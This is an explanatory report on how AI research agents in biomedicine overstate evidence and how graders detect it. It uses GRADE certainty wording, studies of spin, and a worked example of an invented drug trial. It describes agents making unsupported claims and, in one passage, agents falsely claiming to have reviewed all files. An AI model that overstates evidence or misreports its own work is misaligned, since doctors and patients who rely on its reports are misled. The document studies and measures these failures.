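# Over-claiming by AI research agents in biomedicine: what counts as an unsupported claim and how it is detected

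## What do research agents do in biomedicine, and how does medicine grade evidence?

A research agent is a large language model that answers a research question and writes up the result, using tools such as literature search, databases and program code over many steps. In biomedicine, the question may be whether a drug prevents strokes or which tumours a compound is likely to kill, and a doctor, patient or drug company may act on the answer. An over-claim is a statement that is stronger than the evidence behind it. It may be too certain or too broad, overstate the size of an effect, claim causation where the data show only an association, or present a preliminary finding as settled. To recognise an over-claim, a reader has to know what the agent was doing and how strong the evidence was, and medicine has a well-developed method for judging the strength of evidence.

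### The work of a research agent

The simplest job is to summarise a single study. The user provides a paper or an abstract, and the model returns a shorter account, often in plainer words. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can do this from pasted text alone. A chatbot used this way is not strictly an agent, because it uses no tools, but an agent repeats the same step as it reads its search results. The summary is based on one document, so anyone who has that document can check it.

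Synthesizing many studies is harder. Jung's *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* breaks the task into steps. The agent retrieves evidence from the open web, discards irrelevant or poor sources, reasons across the remaining studies, weighs conflicting findings, preserves the uncertainty and writes a conclusion. A qualification can be lost at any step, and a reader who sees only the final paragraph can't easily notice. Expert scientists often spend months on this work, while Google AI Overview, Google AI Mode, OpenAI Deep Research and OpenEvidence, a product for doctors, return a conclusion directly. Jung also cites reports that more than 80% of US physicians use AI systems in their professional work, in part to explore medical questions.

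Other agents produce their own results by analysing data. In *BIORESEARCHER*, Kinas, Krawczyk and colleagues (2026) describe a system that their company, Ingenix.AI, built for translational medicine, the work of turning laboratory findings into treatments. Their opening example concerns an antibody–drug conjugate, an antibody that carries a cell-killing drug to a tumour. If the first drug blocks the enzyme topoisomerase I, which second drug would work best alongside it in lung cancer? A coordinating agent picks a written playbook for that type of question and divides the work among subagents, which have more than 30 tools between them. Some subagents search papers, trial registries and patents, while others write code and run it on genome-scale datasets. Several models then extract the claims from the drafts and debate them before an editing pass assembles the report.

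Kinas and colleagues compare their system, BioResearcher, with two other biomedical agents, CellType and Medea, and with general tools such as OpenAI Deep Research and the coding agent Claude Code. On 50 questions in computational biology, BioResearcher and CellType both answered 89.3% correctly and Claude Code 90.0%, too small a difference to rank them. These figures come from BioResearcher's own developers, and they measure whether an agent computes the right answer, not how firmly it words the conclusion it then draws.

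Companies market the most autonomous systems as "AI scientists". Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes two of them, Robin and Kosmos, from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse in San Francisco. Robin searched the literature, identified a candidate drug for a condition that causes vision loss, proposed experiments to test it and then analysed the data. The evidence for such work is a dataset and code, and someone can read the whole report without opening either.

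### Studies, risks and outcomes

Medical researchers frame a treatment question by its population, intervention, comparison and outcome, or PICO. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, give an example from a review of compression stockings on long flights. The population is anyone on a flight of more than six hours, the intervention is the stockings, and the comparison is no stockings. The reviewers judge several outcomes separately: blood clots in the deep veins with and without symptoms, clots in the surface veins, swelling, clots that reach the lungs, and death.

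Their text is a chapter in the handbook of Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews. In a systematic review, researchers use a stated method to search for every study that fits the question, assess how well each was conducted and, where the results allow, combine them into a single estimate (a meta-analysis). Cochrane reviews are respected enough that Jung and his colleagues use them as the standard for grading AI-written conclusions.

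Reviews draw on two broad types of study. In a randomised trial, investigators assign the treatment at random, so the groups should differ only in the treatment, and a difference in outcome suggests that the treatment caused it. In an observational study, investigators record what happens to people whose treatment was determined by other factors, such as their own choice. Travellers who choose to wear stockings may be older, or more worried about clots, than those who do not, and that difference could explain the result. Epidemiologists call this confounding, and because of it, an observational finding that people who took a drug had fewer heart attacks does not by itself show that the drug prevents heart attacks.

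Relative risk, or risk ratio, is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the comparison group. In nine studies with 2,637 participants, the ratio for deep-vein clots without symptoms was 0.10, so travellers who wore stockings had a tenth of the risk of those who didn't. The 95% confidence interval, the range within which the true effect plausibly lies, was 0.04 to 0.26. If 10 in 1,000 travellers without stockings develop such a clot, about 1 in 1,000 with stockings will. "A 90% reduction" and "nine fewer clots per thousand travellers" therefore describe the same finding, though they leave very different impressions. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Core GRADE 2* that the absolute difference is what matters to patients, because halving a risk can mean a fall from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 20%.

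A ratio of 1 means no difference. For clots in the surface veins, the stockings review found a ratio of 0.45, with an interval from 0.18 to 1.13. The data are compatible with a large reduction and also with a slight increase.

Many trials measure a surrogate outcome, a substitute that investigators expect to predict how a patient feels, functions or survives. For example, a trial may measure blood pressure instead of strokes, or tumour shrinkage instead of survival. Surrogates make trials shorter, smaller and cheaper. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials, depending on the disease area and the definition, use a surrogate as the primary outcome, the one that the trial team names in advance as most important. But the prediction often fails. Guyatt,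 Iorio and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 5*, note that results were frequently disappointing when later trials measured the outcome that mattered to patients.

The stockings review has a similar gap. None of its 2,821 participants had a deep-vein clot with symptoms, a clot in the lungs or a fatal outcome, so the reviewers could not estimate the effect of stockings on any of these. There is good evidence that stockings reduce symptomless clots, but the trials did not show that they prevent deadly clots on flights, even though the second claim sounds like a livelier wording of the first.

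### GRADE and its wording

Reviewers usually rate such evidence with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). More than 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization, have adopted it, and Cochrane requires its authors to use it. Reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, while observational evidence starts at low because of confounding and because the people in each group may differ from the outset.

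Schünemann and colleagues list five reasons for lowering a rating. A serious problem usually costs one level and a very serious one costs two.

- Risk of bias means flaws in how investigators ran the studies. Only one study of surgery for a slipped disc contributed results on symptoms after a year or more; its investigators had not properly concealed which treatment the next patient would receive, and the surgeon rated the outcome while knowing the treatment. That evidence loses two levels.
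- Inconsistency means that studies disagree widely and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness is a mismatch between the question and the studies, as when a question concerns everyone with heart disease and most of the participants also had diabetes. Surrogates fall under this heading. Guyatt and colleagues would take off one level where bone density stands in for fractures, and two where the stand-in is a measure of calcium and phosphate metabolism, which predicts fractures less well.
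- Imprecision means few participants or few events, and so a wide confidence interval.
- Publication bias is the suspicion that unfavourable results stayed in a drawer. Fourteen studies of flavonoids for haemorrhoids found large benefits, but they enrolled only 1,432 patients in all, and most had heavy involvement from sponsors.

Reviewers can also raise a rating, mainly for observational evidence, if the effect is very large, if higher doses go with larger effects, or if the remaining biases would hide the effect rather than create it.

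Each level has a definition and standard wording. *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS* reproduces the definitions, and *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2020) provides the wording.

| Certainty | Meaning | Wording, for a treatment X that lowers a risk |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect lies close to the estimate | X reduces the risk |
| Moderate | The true effect is likely to be close to the estimate but could differ substantially | X probably (or likely) reduces the risk |
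| Low | The true effect may differ substantially from the estimate | X may reduce the risk; the evidence suggests X reduces the risk |
| Very low | The true effect is likely to differ substantially from the estimate | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of X on the risk |

Separate phrases describe the size of the effect ("a large reduction", "reduces slightly", "little to no difference"), so a full sentence states both size and certainty. Without the size wording, the template gives three different verb phrases for the flight review's findings. Stockings *reduce* symptomless deep-vein clots (high certainty). They *probably reduce* surface-vein clots (moderate certainty, because the interval includes no difference). They *may reduce* swelling (low certainty, because the investigators used an unvalidated scale and the people who scored the swelling could know who had worn stockings).

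Swelling fell by an estimated 4.7 points on a ten-point scale, with a confidence interval from 4.5 to 4.9. Because the effect is large and the interval very narrow, a writer who looked only at the numbers would state this result more boldly than any other. The weakness is in how the investigators measured swelling, which a confidence interval does not account for.

Santesso and colleagues give an example from a review of whether waiving fees leads more people to have cataract surgery. Uptake nearly doubled (risk ratio 1.94, interval 1.14 to 3.31), but the certainty of the evidence was low, so the conclusion should say that waiving fees "may increase" uptake. An author who writes that it "increases" uptake and leaves out the certainty rating presents the finding as settled.

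Readers' understanding of these words is less certain than the table makes it look. Santesso and colleagues tested the phrases in workshops and in a survey of 110 people, 72% of whom described themselves as methodologists of reviews or guidelines and only 13% as readers of reviews. Of the 85 who answered the question, 84 agreed that a conclusion should reflect both the size of the effect and the certainty of the evidence, but there was less agreement on the words for low certainty. More than half found "suggests" unacceptable for this purpose, though it stayed in the final list, and some remarked that "may" also means "may not". The template is best understood as a convention among specialists, and lay readers may not take "probably" in an AI-written answer to mean "moderate certainty".

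The template is also designed for describing the effects of treatments. Data-analysing agents often reach other kinds of conclusions, for example that tumours lacking a certain gene are sensitive to a certain drug, and the template has no wording for these. In one such case study, BioResearcher's report ranked one candidate gene as the best supported, another as "exploratory" and a third as plausible but with weaker support in the patient data. These distinctions are sensible, but nobody has defined what each label requires.

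### Spin

Human authors overstated their findings long before language models did. Researchers who study medical publishing call this spin, which *"Spin" in wound care research* (Lockyer, Hodgson and colleagues, 2013) defines as reporting that potentially misrepresents results and misleads readers. Most counts of spin cover trials whose primary outcome was not statistically significant, meaning that the data did not rule out there being no effect. An upbeat conclusion is easiest to spot in these trials.

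Spin is common in such trials. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, a systematic review of earlier counts, reports a median prevalence of about 60% in both abstracts and main texts. Later studies of single specialties give similar figures. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* finds spin in 57% of the abstracts and 67% of the main texts of 93 reports. *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* finds at least one instance in 31 (53%) of 59 trials from the field's leading journals in 2019 and 2020.

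*Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found spin in 25 of 71 trials (35%). The most common form was optimistic language, such as calling a non-significant result "encouraging" or describing a "trend toward improvement". The next most common was shifting emphasis to a secondary outcome with a favorable result. The rates from these studies do not form a trend because their samples and definitions differ. Across all kinds of trial, the systematic review found rates from 9.7% to 100%.

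Because the source material is already biased towards over-claiming, a research agent can over-claim about a trial even when it copies the abstract faithfully.

Deciding whether a sentence is spin takes judgement, as does assigning a GRADE rating, so careful studies have two people judge independently and report how well they agreed. Cohen's kappa measures that agreement after correcting for chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. If two raters each label half of all sentences as spin, they are expected to agree on 50% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

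## When is a claim unsupported?

Two raters can agree that a sentence claims too much only if they compare it with the same evidence. In an invented trial, investigators randomly assigned 400 hospital inpatients over 65 to drug X or a placebo, 200 to each, and counted deaths over the next 90 days. In the drug group 24 patients died (12%), and in the placebo group 30 died (15%), so the relative risk is 0.12 / 0.15 = 0.80.

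The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.49 to 1.32. Statisticians calculate it on the logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of √(1/24 − 1/200 + 1/30 − 1/200), or about 0.25. The standard error depends far more on the number of deaths, which was only 54, than on the number of patients. The best estimate is that X would prevent 30 deaths among 1,000 such patients, but the interval runs from 77 fewer deaths to 48 more.

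### Support and truth

A claim is unsupported when the stated evidence is too weak to establish it as worded. Whether the claim is true is a separate question. Suppose that drug X really lowers the risk of death among inpatients over 65 by 20%, and that the trial estimates exactly that reduction from a difference of six deaths between its groups. The claim "X reduces deaths among inpatients over 65" is then true, but the trial doesn't support it, because a drug with no effect would produce a difference of six or more deaths, in either direction, in roughly four out of ten such trials.

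A well-supported claim can also be false. A large trial can show a clear reduction by chance or because of an unnoticed flaw, and even a careful writer who reports it will then be wrong. Babaiha, Geissler and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* about numbers that software extracts from papers. A number can be correctly copied, traceable to its source and consistent with the other figures, and still come from a biased study or one with too few participants.

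Instructions for graders usually separate whether a claim is supported from whether it is correct. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) tells raters to ignore whether the source document is correct or trustworthy, and leaves that to a separate task. *RIGOURATE* (2026) scores scientific claims from 0 (no exaggeration) to 1 (major exaggeration) based on whether the wording goes beyond the paper's own evidence, not whether the claim is correct. Under the rules in *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), an answer written with no retrieved evidence counts as unsupported even if it is accurate.

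An unsupported claim also differs from a contradicted one, which the evidence shows to be false. The trial contradicts "X doubles the risk of death", because a ratio of 2.0 lies well outside the interval, but it neither establishes nor contradicts "X reduces the risk of death". *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* tells graders that rejecting the evidence for a statement does not establish the opposite, and that a statement is not false just because a source doesn't mention it.

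Many AI-written statements fall into this middle ground. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026), doctors compared 129 individual facts from AI-written conclusions with the Cochrane review on the same question. They labelled 54 supported, 56 not supported and 19 contradicted. The unsupported facts made up about three quarters of those that failed, and some of them may well be true.

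### The choice of evidence

Whether a claim counts as unsupported can depend on which evidence the grader checks it against. The narrowest choice is the passage that the model quotes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 language models 222 clinical questions and sections of four American guidelines on cardiovascular disease and diabetes, and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to each claim. Another language model judged whether the quotation supported the whole claim, without seeing the rest of the guideline. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. When Zhang and colleagues searched the sections the model had read for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%.

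For GPT-5.4, the same two figures were 75.6% and 92.7%. The gap between the models therefore shrinks from more than 38 points to less than 8 when the grader can use the whole section. The lower figures measure how easily a reader can check a claim where it appears, and the higher ones are closer to a measure of over-claiming.

Most readers who check a claim will open the cited paper, so even a correct claim needs a citation that supports it. In *OpenBioRQ*, a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, Jeong (2026) describes a model that put the efficacy of an mRNA vaccine against symptomatic Covid-19 at about 91%. The figure was roughly correct and the model named the right trial, but the identifier it attached belonged to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. Jeong therefore checks separately whether a cited paper exists and whether it supports the sentence.

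*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) also considers whether a citation reflects how the model arrived at its answer. A model can write a sentence from memory and then find a paper that happens to agree with it. The cited paper still supports the sentence, because support depends on what the evidence contains, not on how the model came to the claim.

Because spin is so common, a paper's prose may support a claim that its results do not. If the investigators had written in their abstract that X "shows promise in reducing mortality", an agent that repeated the phrase would match the abstract but go beyond the data. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) addresses this problem for claims from computer-science papers, with a rule that would also suit medicine. It instructs the judge to count only results and facts as evidence, and not to treat an entry that merely repeats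 the authors' judgement as support for that judgement.

An agent usually reads more than it cites. Suppose it cited the trial of X but had also retrieved a meta-analysis of twelve larger trials that found a clear reduction in deaths. The citation doesn't support "X reduces mortality", but the agent's reading does, so the agent should fix the citation rather than weaken the claim. Claims about the agent's thoroughness, such as "I reviewed all the files", should also be checked against a record of what it read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compares such claims with a log of the files whose content reached the agent. The test is lenient because it counts a file as touched if even one line unique to that file reached the agent.

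The broadest option is to check a claim against the whole literature. Nobody can read all of it for every claim, so Jung and colleagues used a Cochrane review instead. In their main tests, they blocked the agents from that review, and the search tools returned nothing published after it, so the agents and the graders worked from different evidence. An agent could describe the studies it had found accurately and still fail, because the reviewers had found more studies or had judged the same ones more harshly. The doctors among the graders read the full review, while the language model that did most of the grading saw only the abstract and the plain-language summary, so a fact that appears only in the main text could pass with the doctors and fail with the model.

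When an agent analyses data itself, the evidence is its dataset, its code and everything it computed, including results it left out of its write-up. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) grades such work, with separate categories for over-claims and omitted limitations. If an agent compares X with placebo in twenty subgroups and reports only the one with a striking difference, the number may be correct, but the conclusion is unsupported. By the usual 5% standard for significance, about one comparison in twenty looks striking by chance.

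The wording of a claim often indicates which evidence to judge it against. A claim that begins "the trial found" is about that trial, while the unqualified claim "X reduces mortality" is about everything known on X, and one trial with 54 deaths will rarely be enough to support it. Either way, a grader should name the evidence in the verdict, writing "unsupported by the cited paper" rather than just "unsupported".

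### The four parts of a claim

Saying that a claim is too strong does not tell the writer what to change. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, offers a more systematic account, in which a claim has four parts:

- The hypothesis is the proposed fact about the world, for example that X prevents deaths.
- The strength is how much the writer asserts about it, from a mere candidate to a general principle.
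- The boundary is where the writer says it holds, including the population and the conditions.
- The status is how settled the writer presents it as being: possible, supported, demonstrated, explained, discovered, or translated into practical use.

One hypothesis can therefore lead to very different claims. In Li's example, a writer can say that an AI system proposed a disease mechanism, that the mechanism was supported in particular cell lines, that it is a general principle of the disease, or that the system discovered a clinically validated therapy. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before.

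The boundary of a claim is the easiest part to write down. Babaiha and colleagues list what a numerical claim in biomedicine has to specify, and fill in the list for the main trial of the Covid-19 vaccine BNT162b2. The claim covers people aged 16 or over with no evidence of earlier infection, who received two doses of vaccine or placebo 21 days apart. The outcome was confirmed Covid-19 with symptoms at least seven days after the second dose. Efficacy was 95.0% (interval 90.3% to 97.6%), based on 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, with a median follow-up of two months. The statement "the vaccine prevents Covid-19" leaves out nearly all of these limits. For X, the equivalent list is inpatients over 65, comparison with placebo, death as the outcome, and a period of 90 days.

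Strength and status are harder to tell apart. Li's glossary gives "possible", "supported" and "demonstrated" as examples of both. A grader who scored the two separately might therefore count the same fault twice.

Li then asks what evidence a claim requires and what the available evidence provides. If the evidence covers the requirement, the claim is "licensed", which is Li's word for supported. If it falls short, the researcher can collect more evidence or weaken the claim, by narrowing the boundary, lowering the strength or the status, or replacing the hypothesis with a more modest one. In slightly simplified notation, the rule for weakening a claim C in the light of evidence E is:

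Cal(C, E) = the strongest members of {claims no stronger than C} ∩ {claims that E licenses}

The rule selects the strongest claims that survive, so it prohibits over-hedging as well as over-claiming. A researcher who has good evidence that X saves lives but writes only that X "merits further study" breaks the rule. Li adds a minimal claim that any evidence licenses, namely that nothing beyond a proposal is justified, so at least one claim always survives.

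Li applies the rule to Google's Co-Scientist, a system of several agents that generates and ranks hypotheses. Laboratory tests of selected drugs support the claim that the system generated candidate drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia and that some of them showed anti-tumour activity in specific leukaemia cell lines, with experts guiding the validation. The tests don't support the claim an enthusiastic reader might make, that the system discovered new treatments for the disease.

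### Where should the weakening stop?

The leukaemia example is persuasive because cells in a dish are so plainly different from patients in a clinic. The trial of X is a harder test. The grader can narrow the claim "X reduces mortality in hospital patients" to inpatients over 65, over 90 days and against placebo, but it is still unsupported because the interval includes an increase in deaths. The grader therefore has to lower the claim's strength or status. "X probably reduces mortality", "X may reduce mortality" and "X is worth testing in a larger trial" are all weaker. Under the rule, the grader chooses the strongest one that the evidence supports, which requires already knowing which ones it supports.

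Li leaves each field to decide when a claim is unsupported. The paper offers a ladder of seven levels, from a hypothesis proposed by an AI system to a claim that is ready for use. To say that a finding is supported "in the present experimental system", a researcher needs a controlled experiment, statistics and controls on the measurements. The trial of X has a control group and statistics, so a grader who applied these requirements literally could place it on that level even though its result is compatible with harm. Li also lists seven dimensions of evidence, including directness, reproducibility and size of effect, but the list omits precision, and imprecision is this trial's main weakness. The ladder is meant as a template for each field to complete, but a grader cannot use it without filling these gaps.

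There may also be more than one correct place to stop weakening a claim. "X may reduce deaths" and "X is unlikely to raise the risk of death by more than about a third" are both weaker than "X reduces deaths", but neither is stronger than the other. Li accepts this and bases the choice on the field's conventions and the purpose of the text.

GRADE provides most of the guidance needed to decide how strongly to word a claim about a treatment's effect. With only 54 deaths and an interval that runs from halving the risk to raising it by a third, reviewers would probably lower the certainty two levels for imprecision, from high to low, and write "X may reduce deaths". A reviewer who lowered it only one level would write "X probably reduces deaths", so the exact wording still depends on judgement.

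A grader has an easier job than an editor because the grader only has to decide whether a sentence passes as it stands, while the editor must find the right replacement. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* defines its labels for the grader's task. A claim is "supported" if the results establish it at the strength and scope stated, and "overstated" if they support only a weaker or narrower version. Two graders can both label "X reduces mortality" as overstated while disagreeing about whether to qualify it with "probably" or "may". They still need a shared threshold for borderline sentences, which Li's account does not provide.

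### Common forms of over-claim

Graders often look for familiar faults instead of breaking every claim into parts. *meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to produce systematic reviews. The system's software scans the finished text for 12 listed patterns. Lin and Yeh have not measured how well the scan works, but the list is useful. The table shows eight of the patterns with the paper's examples, and adds the evidence each example would need.

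| Form | Example from Lin and Yeh | What the sentence would need |
|---|---|---|
| Wider population | "All patients with cancer should", from a study of one type of breast cancer | Studies of the other patients, or strong reasons to expect the same effect in them |
| Causation from association | "Smoking caused increased mortality", from a cohort study | Randomised trials, or observational evidence strong enough to exclude other explanations |
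| Certainty despite a wide interval | "This clearly demonstrates" | An interval that excludes no effect |
| Unmeasured outcome | A conclusion about safety from data on efficacy alone | Studies that recorded harms |
| Longer time span | "Long-term survival benefit", from 12 months of data | Follow-up over the period claimed |
| Absent comparator | "Superior to standard chemotherapy", without a direct comparison | A trial against standard chemotherapy, or a sound indirect comparison |
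| No evidence read as no effect | "No difference in mortality was found", from two trials with 200 patients | An interval narrow enough to exclude any difference that matters |
| Advice without an evidence grade | "Clinicians should prescribe" | A certainty rating, and a weighing of benefits against harms |

Whether a claim is supported depends on the evidence it is judged against. Decades of research of many kinds have established that smoking increases mortality, so saying so is an over-claim only when it is presented as a conclusion from one cohort study.

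The remaining patterns include superlatives without a citation, such as "the most effective treatment", and firm statements about an average effect when the pooled studies disagree. Another is treating a very small p-value as a sign of a large effect. A p-value depends on both the number of participants and the size of the effect, so a huge trial can give a tiny p-value for a difference that no patient would notice. The last pattern is an omission, in which the writer discusses benefits at length but gives harms only one sentence.

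### Six conclusions from one trial

An agent could end its report on X in any of the following ways. The evidence in each case is the trial alone.

1. "X reduces mortality in hospital inpatients over 65." This is unsupported. The population is right and the best estimate points in the right direction, but the data are also compatible with a rise in deaths. The claim may be true, and the trial does not contradict it.

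2. "X cuts the risk of death by 20%." This is unsupported too, although the agent has copied the number correctly. The sentence presents the best estimate as the established size of the effect, when the true figure could plausibly be a cut of half or a rise of nearly a third. "The best estimate was a 20% reduction, with an interval from a 51% reduction to a 32% increase" would be supported.

3. "X has no effect on mortality." A writer may reach this conclusion because the result was not statistically significant and the wording seems cautious. It is as unsupported as the claim that X works. Even if X truly prevented a third of deaths, about two in three trials of this size would fail to reach significance. To rule out a change of more than about 10% in either direction, investigators would need roughly 4,800 patients in each group, assuming that 15% died in both. What the agent can say is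 that the trial did not settle whether X affects mortality.

4. "X improves long-term survival in hospital patients." The trial cannot support this for three separate reasons: the interval includes harm, the investigators stopped counting after 90 days, and they enrolled nobody aged 65 or under. A trial of the same design with 40,000 patients might remove the first problem, but it would leave the other two untouched.

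5. "Fewer patients died with X (12%) than with placebo (15%)." As a report of what happened in the trial, this is supported. Li separates such a literal claim from the implied claim that a title, a figure or the surrounding text suggests. When this sentence stands alone as the conclusion, most readers will infer that X prevented the missing deaths, and the trial does not support that. A grader who checks sentences one at a time would pass it. One who asks what a reader will believe would ask for the missing caveat.

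6. "In inpatients over 65, X may reduce deaths within 90 days, but the trial was too small to rule out an increase." This is supported. It keeps to the patients and the period that the investigators studied, gives the direction of the best estimate, and states the uncertainty. An agent that retreated further, to "nothing is known about the effect of X on mortality", would be over-hedging, because the trial makes it unlikely that X doubles the risk of death or cuts it by two thirds.

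## How does a missing caveat differ from a wrong claim?

Two of the six conclusions about drug X would mislead a reader in much the same way but need different corrections. "X reduces mortality in hospital inpatients over 65" needs rewording, because the trial does not establish it. "Fewer patients died with X (12%) than with placebo (15%)" can stay as it is because the percentages are correct, but it needs an added caveat that the trial was too small to rule out an increase in deaths.

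A wrong claim is a statement that the evidence contradicts or fails to establish, whereas a missing caveat lets readers draw a mistaken inference from what the writer states, such as concluding from the percentages alone that X prevented deaths.

*Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin*, a review of physiotherapy trials, contains a wrong claim about *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), an experiment on spin in cancer research known as the SPIIN trial. Clinicians in the experiment who read abstracts with spin rated the trials as less rigorous, but the review reports that they rated the methods as more rigorous. The citation is genuine, but adding a caveat would not correct the claim, because "more" has to be replaced with "less".

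A quick way to tell a missing caveat from a wrong claim is to add the caveat and check whether the sentence still makes sense. "X reduces mortality, although it may increase mortality" contradicts itself, so the original claim was wrong. "Fewer patients died with X, although chance could easily explain the difference" is consistent, so the original claim was only incomplete.

A grader can find wrong claims by checking each sentence against the evidence. A missing caveat has no sentence to check, and every writer leaves out countless true statements about a study, so the grader needs a way to decide which omissions matter.

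### A test for omissions

One test of whether a missing caveat matters is whether adding it would change what a competent reader concludes or does. The evidence must also support the caveat, since an invented warning of blindness would change readers' conclusions too.

A report that gives only the bare percentages needs to include the width of the interval, because a doctor who learns that the data are compatible with 48 extra deaths per 1,000 patients will stop thinking of X as a drug that saves lives. If the investigators had recruited from eleven hospitals, leaving that out would change few doctors' conclusions. Whether the 90-day limit matters depends on the question. It matters to a doctor considering prescribing X for years, but hardly at all to one trying to get a patient through a two-week admission.

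The test covers conclusions as well as actions because readers pass conclusions on. A doctor with no plans to prescribe X may still tell a colleague that it works, or help write a guideline. But almost any added sentence will shift somebody's opinion a little, so a grader also needs a threshold. GRADE offers a reasonable one for treatment effects, under which a caveat matters if it would change the reader's certainty by at least one level, say from "reduces" to "probably reduces", or if it changes the patients, comparison or outcome that the conclusion is about.

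The competent reader should be the person the text is written for, who understands its ordinary terms but has not read the study. An expert in trial methods would supply most caveats unaided, so almost none would count as missing, while a very credulous reader would need a warning after almost every sentence. If an agent writes that coffee drinkers had fewer strokes, an epidemiologist will see an association that confounding might explain, but many other readers will infer that coffee prevents strokes. *Causal theory error in college students' understanding of science studies* describes this error as a general human tendency and suggests that extensive training in research methods may not be the best way to correct it. The same sentence can therefore be complete in a report for epidemiologists but lack a caveat in an answer to a patient.

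Some disclosures that seem important may fail the test. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure and Boutron randomised general practitioners to three arms and found no evidence that disclosing funding or conflicts of interest greatly changed the doctors' confidence in a trial's conclusions, though a smaller effect remains possible. Journals also have reasons to print the funder's name besides helping readers judge one result, so failing the test shows only that leaving out a disclosure is not an over-claim.

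### Experiments on readers

Investigators can run the test directly by giving similar readers two versions of a text, but they have rarely done so. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* found that only 2 of 35 reports on spin examined its effect on readers, and only one of those looked at actual decisions.

In the SPIIN trial, one of the two, investigators collected abstracts of cancer trials whose primary outcome was not statistically significant and whose conclusions contained spin. They rewrote the abstracts without the spin and randomly assigned 300 clinicians to assess either an original or a rewritten abstract, without telling them the hypothesis. The clinicians were experienced in reading research, as corresponding authors of trial reports, trial investigators or reviewers of French national grants. Those who read an original abstract rated the treatment's benefit 0.71 points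 higher on a scale from 0 to 10 than those who read a rewritten one (interval 0.07 to 1.35).

The readers of the original abstracts also rated the trials 0.59 points less rigorous, so they may have sensed a weakness and still thought the treatment more beneficial. Their interest in reading the full article was 0.77 points higher. The two groups did not differ significantly on whether anyone should run another trial, which was the closest the experiment came to measuring what readers would do. The effect on perceived benefit is small and its confidence interval almost reaches zero, but these readers could have been expected to discount the spin entirely.

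Patients reacted more strongly in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019), which recruited 900 members of Inspire, an online community for patients and carers. More than half of the participants said they relied on news stories when making health decisions. Each participant read one news story about a drug, either with its original spin or in a rewritten version, and rated how likely the drug was to benefit patients, from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely).

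| Study behind the news story | Mean with spin | Mean without spin | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or laboratory study | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early trial in patients, not randomised | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Later randomised trial | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

The questions about safety, the size of the benefit and whether doctors should soon offer the drug gave consistent results. The trials and SPIIN used different texts and questions, so patients and clinicians can be compared only roughly. Boutron and colleagues suggest that trialists have more practice reading research, and that an abstract, unlike a news story, usually gives the design, the sample size and the estimated effect.

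These three trials tested thorough edits rather than caveats alone. The researchers added cautions to all the stories, but they also changed every headline and deleted promotional wording and many expert interviews, so nobody can tell how much of the two-point drop came from the cautions.

Even a blunt caveat may leave readers more optimistic than the evidence allows. In the rewritten stories, the standard caution for animal and laboratory studies included the statement that less than 1% of drugs tested this way win approval for patients. Readers of those stories still rated the chance of benefit at 5.8 out of 10 on average, higher than the 4.9 from readers of cautious stories about randomised trials, though the drugs were different.

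Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, come closer to testing a caveat by itself. Their participants read science news with or without a caveat, such as a call for further research to validate the results. Readers judged the researchers more cautious when the caveat was included, and found the stories just as interesting. But readers can judge researchers cautious without lowering their estimate of a drug's benefit. The evidence that spin raises readers' estimates of benefit is therefore stronger than the evidence that a caveat alone lowers them.

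A caveat can only work if it reaches the reader. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* counted 428 causal statements about correlational research in press releases, of which only 62 (14%) came with a caveat. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) later ran a trial, reported in *Claims of causality in health news*, that randomised 312 press releases from nine British press offices. For some of the releases, the team suggested a sentence explaining whether the study could show cause and effect, which the press office was free to refuse. For a study linking wine to cancer, the sentence would explain that an observational design cannot show that wine caused the extra risk. The team then searched for caveats in the 2,257 news items that followed.

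When a press release contained such a caveat, 20% of the resulting news items did too, compared with under 1% when it did not. That comparison groups the press releases by what the offices finally published rather than by randomised group. When the groups were compared as randomised, the figures were 15% and 10%. This difference was small enough that it could be due to chance, partly because many offices had begun to write caveats without prompting. Neither analysis found that caveats reduced the chance of news coverage.

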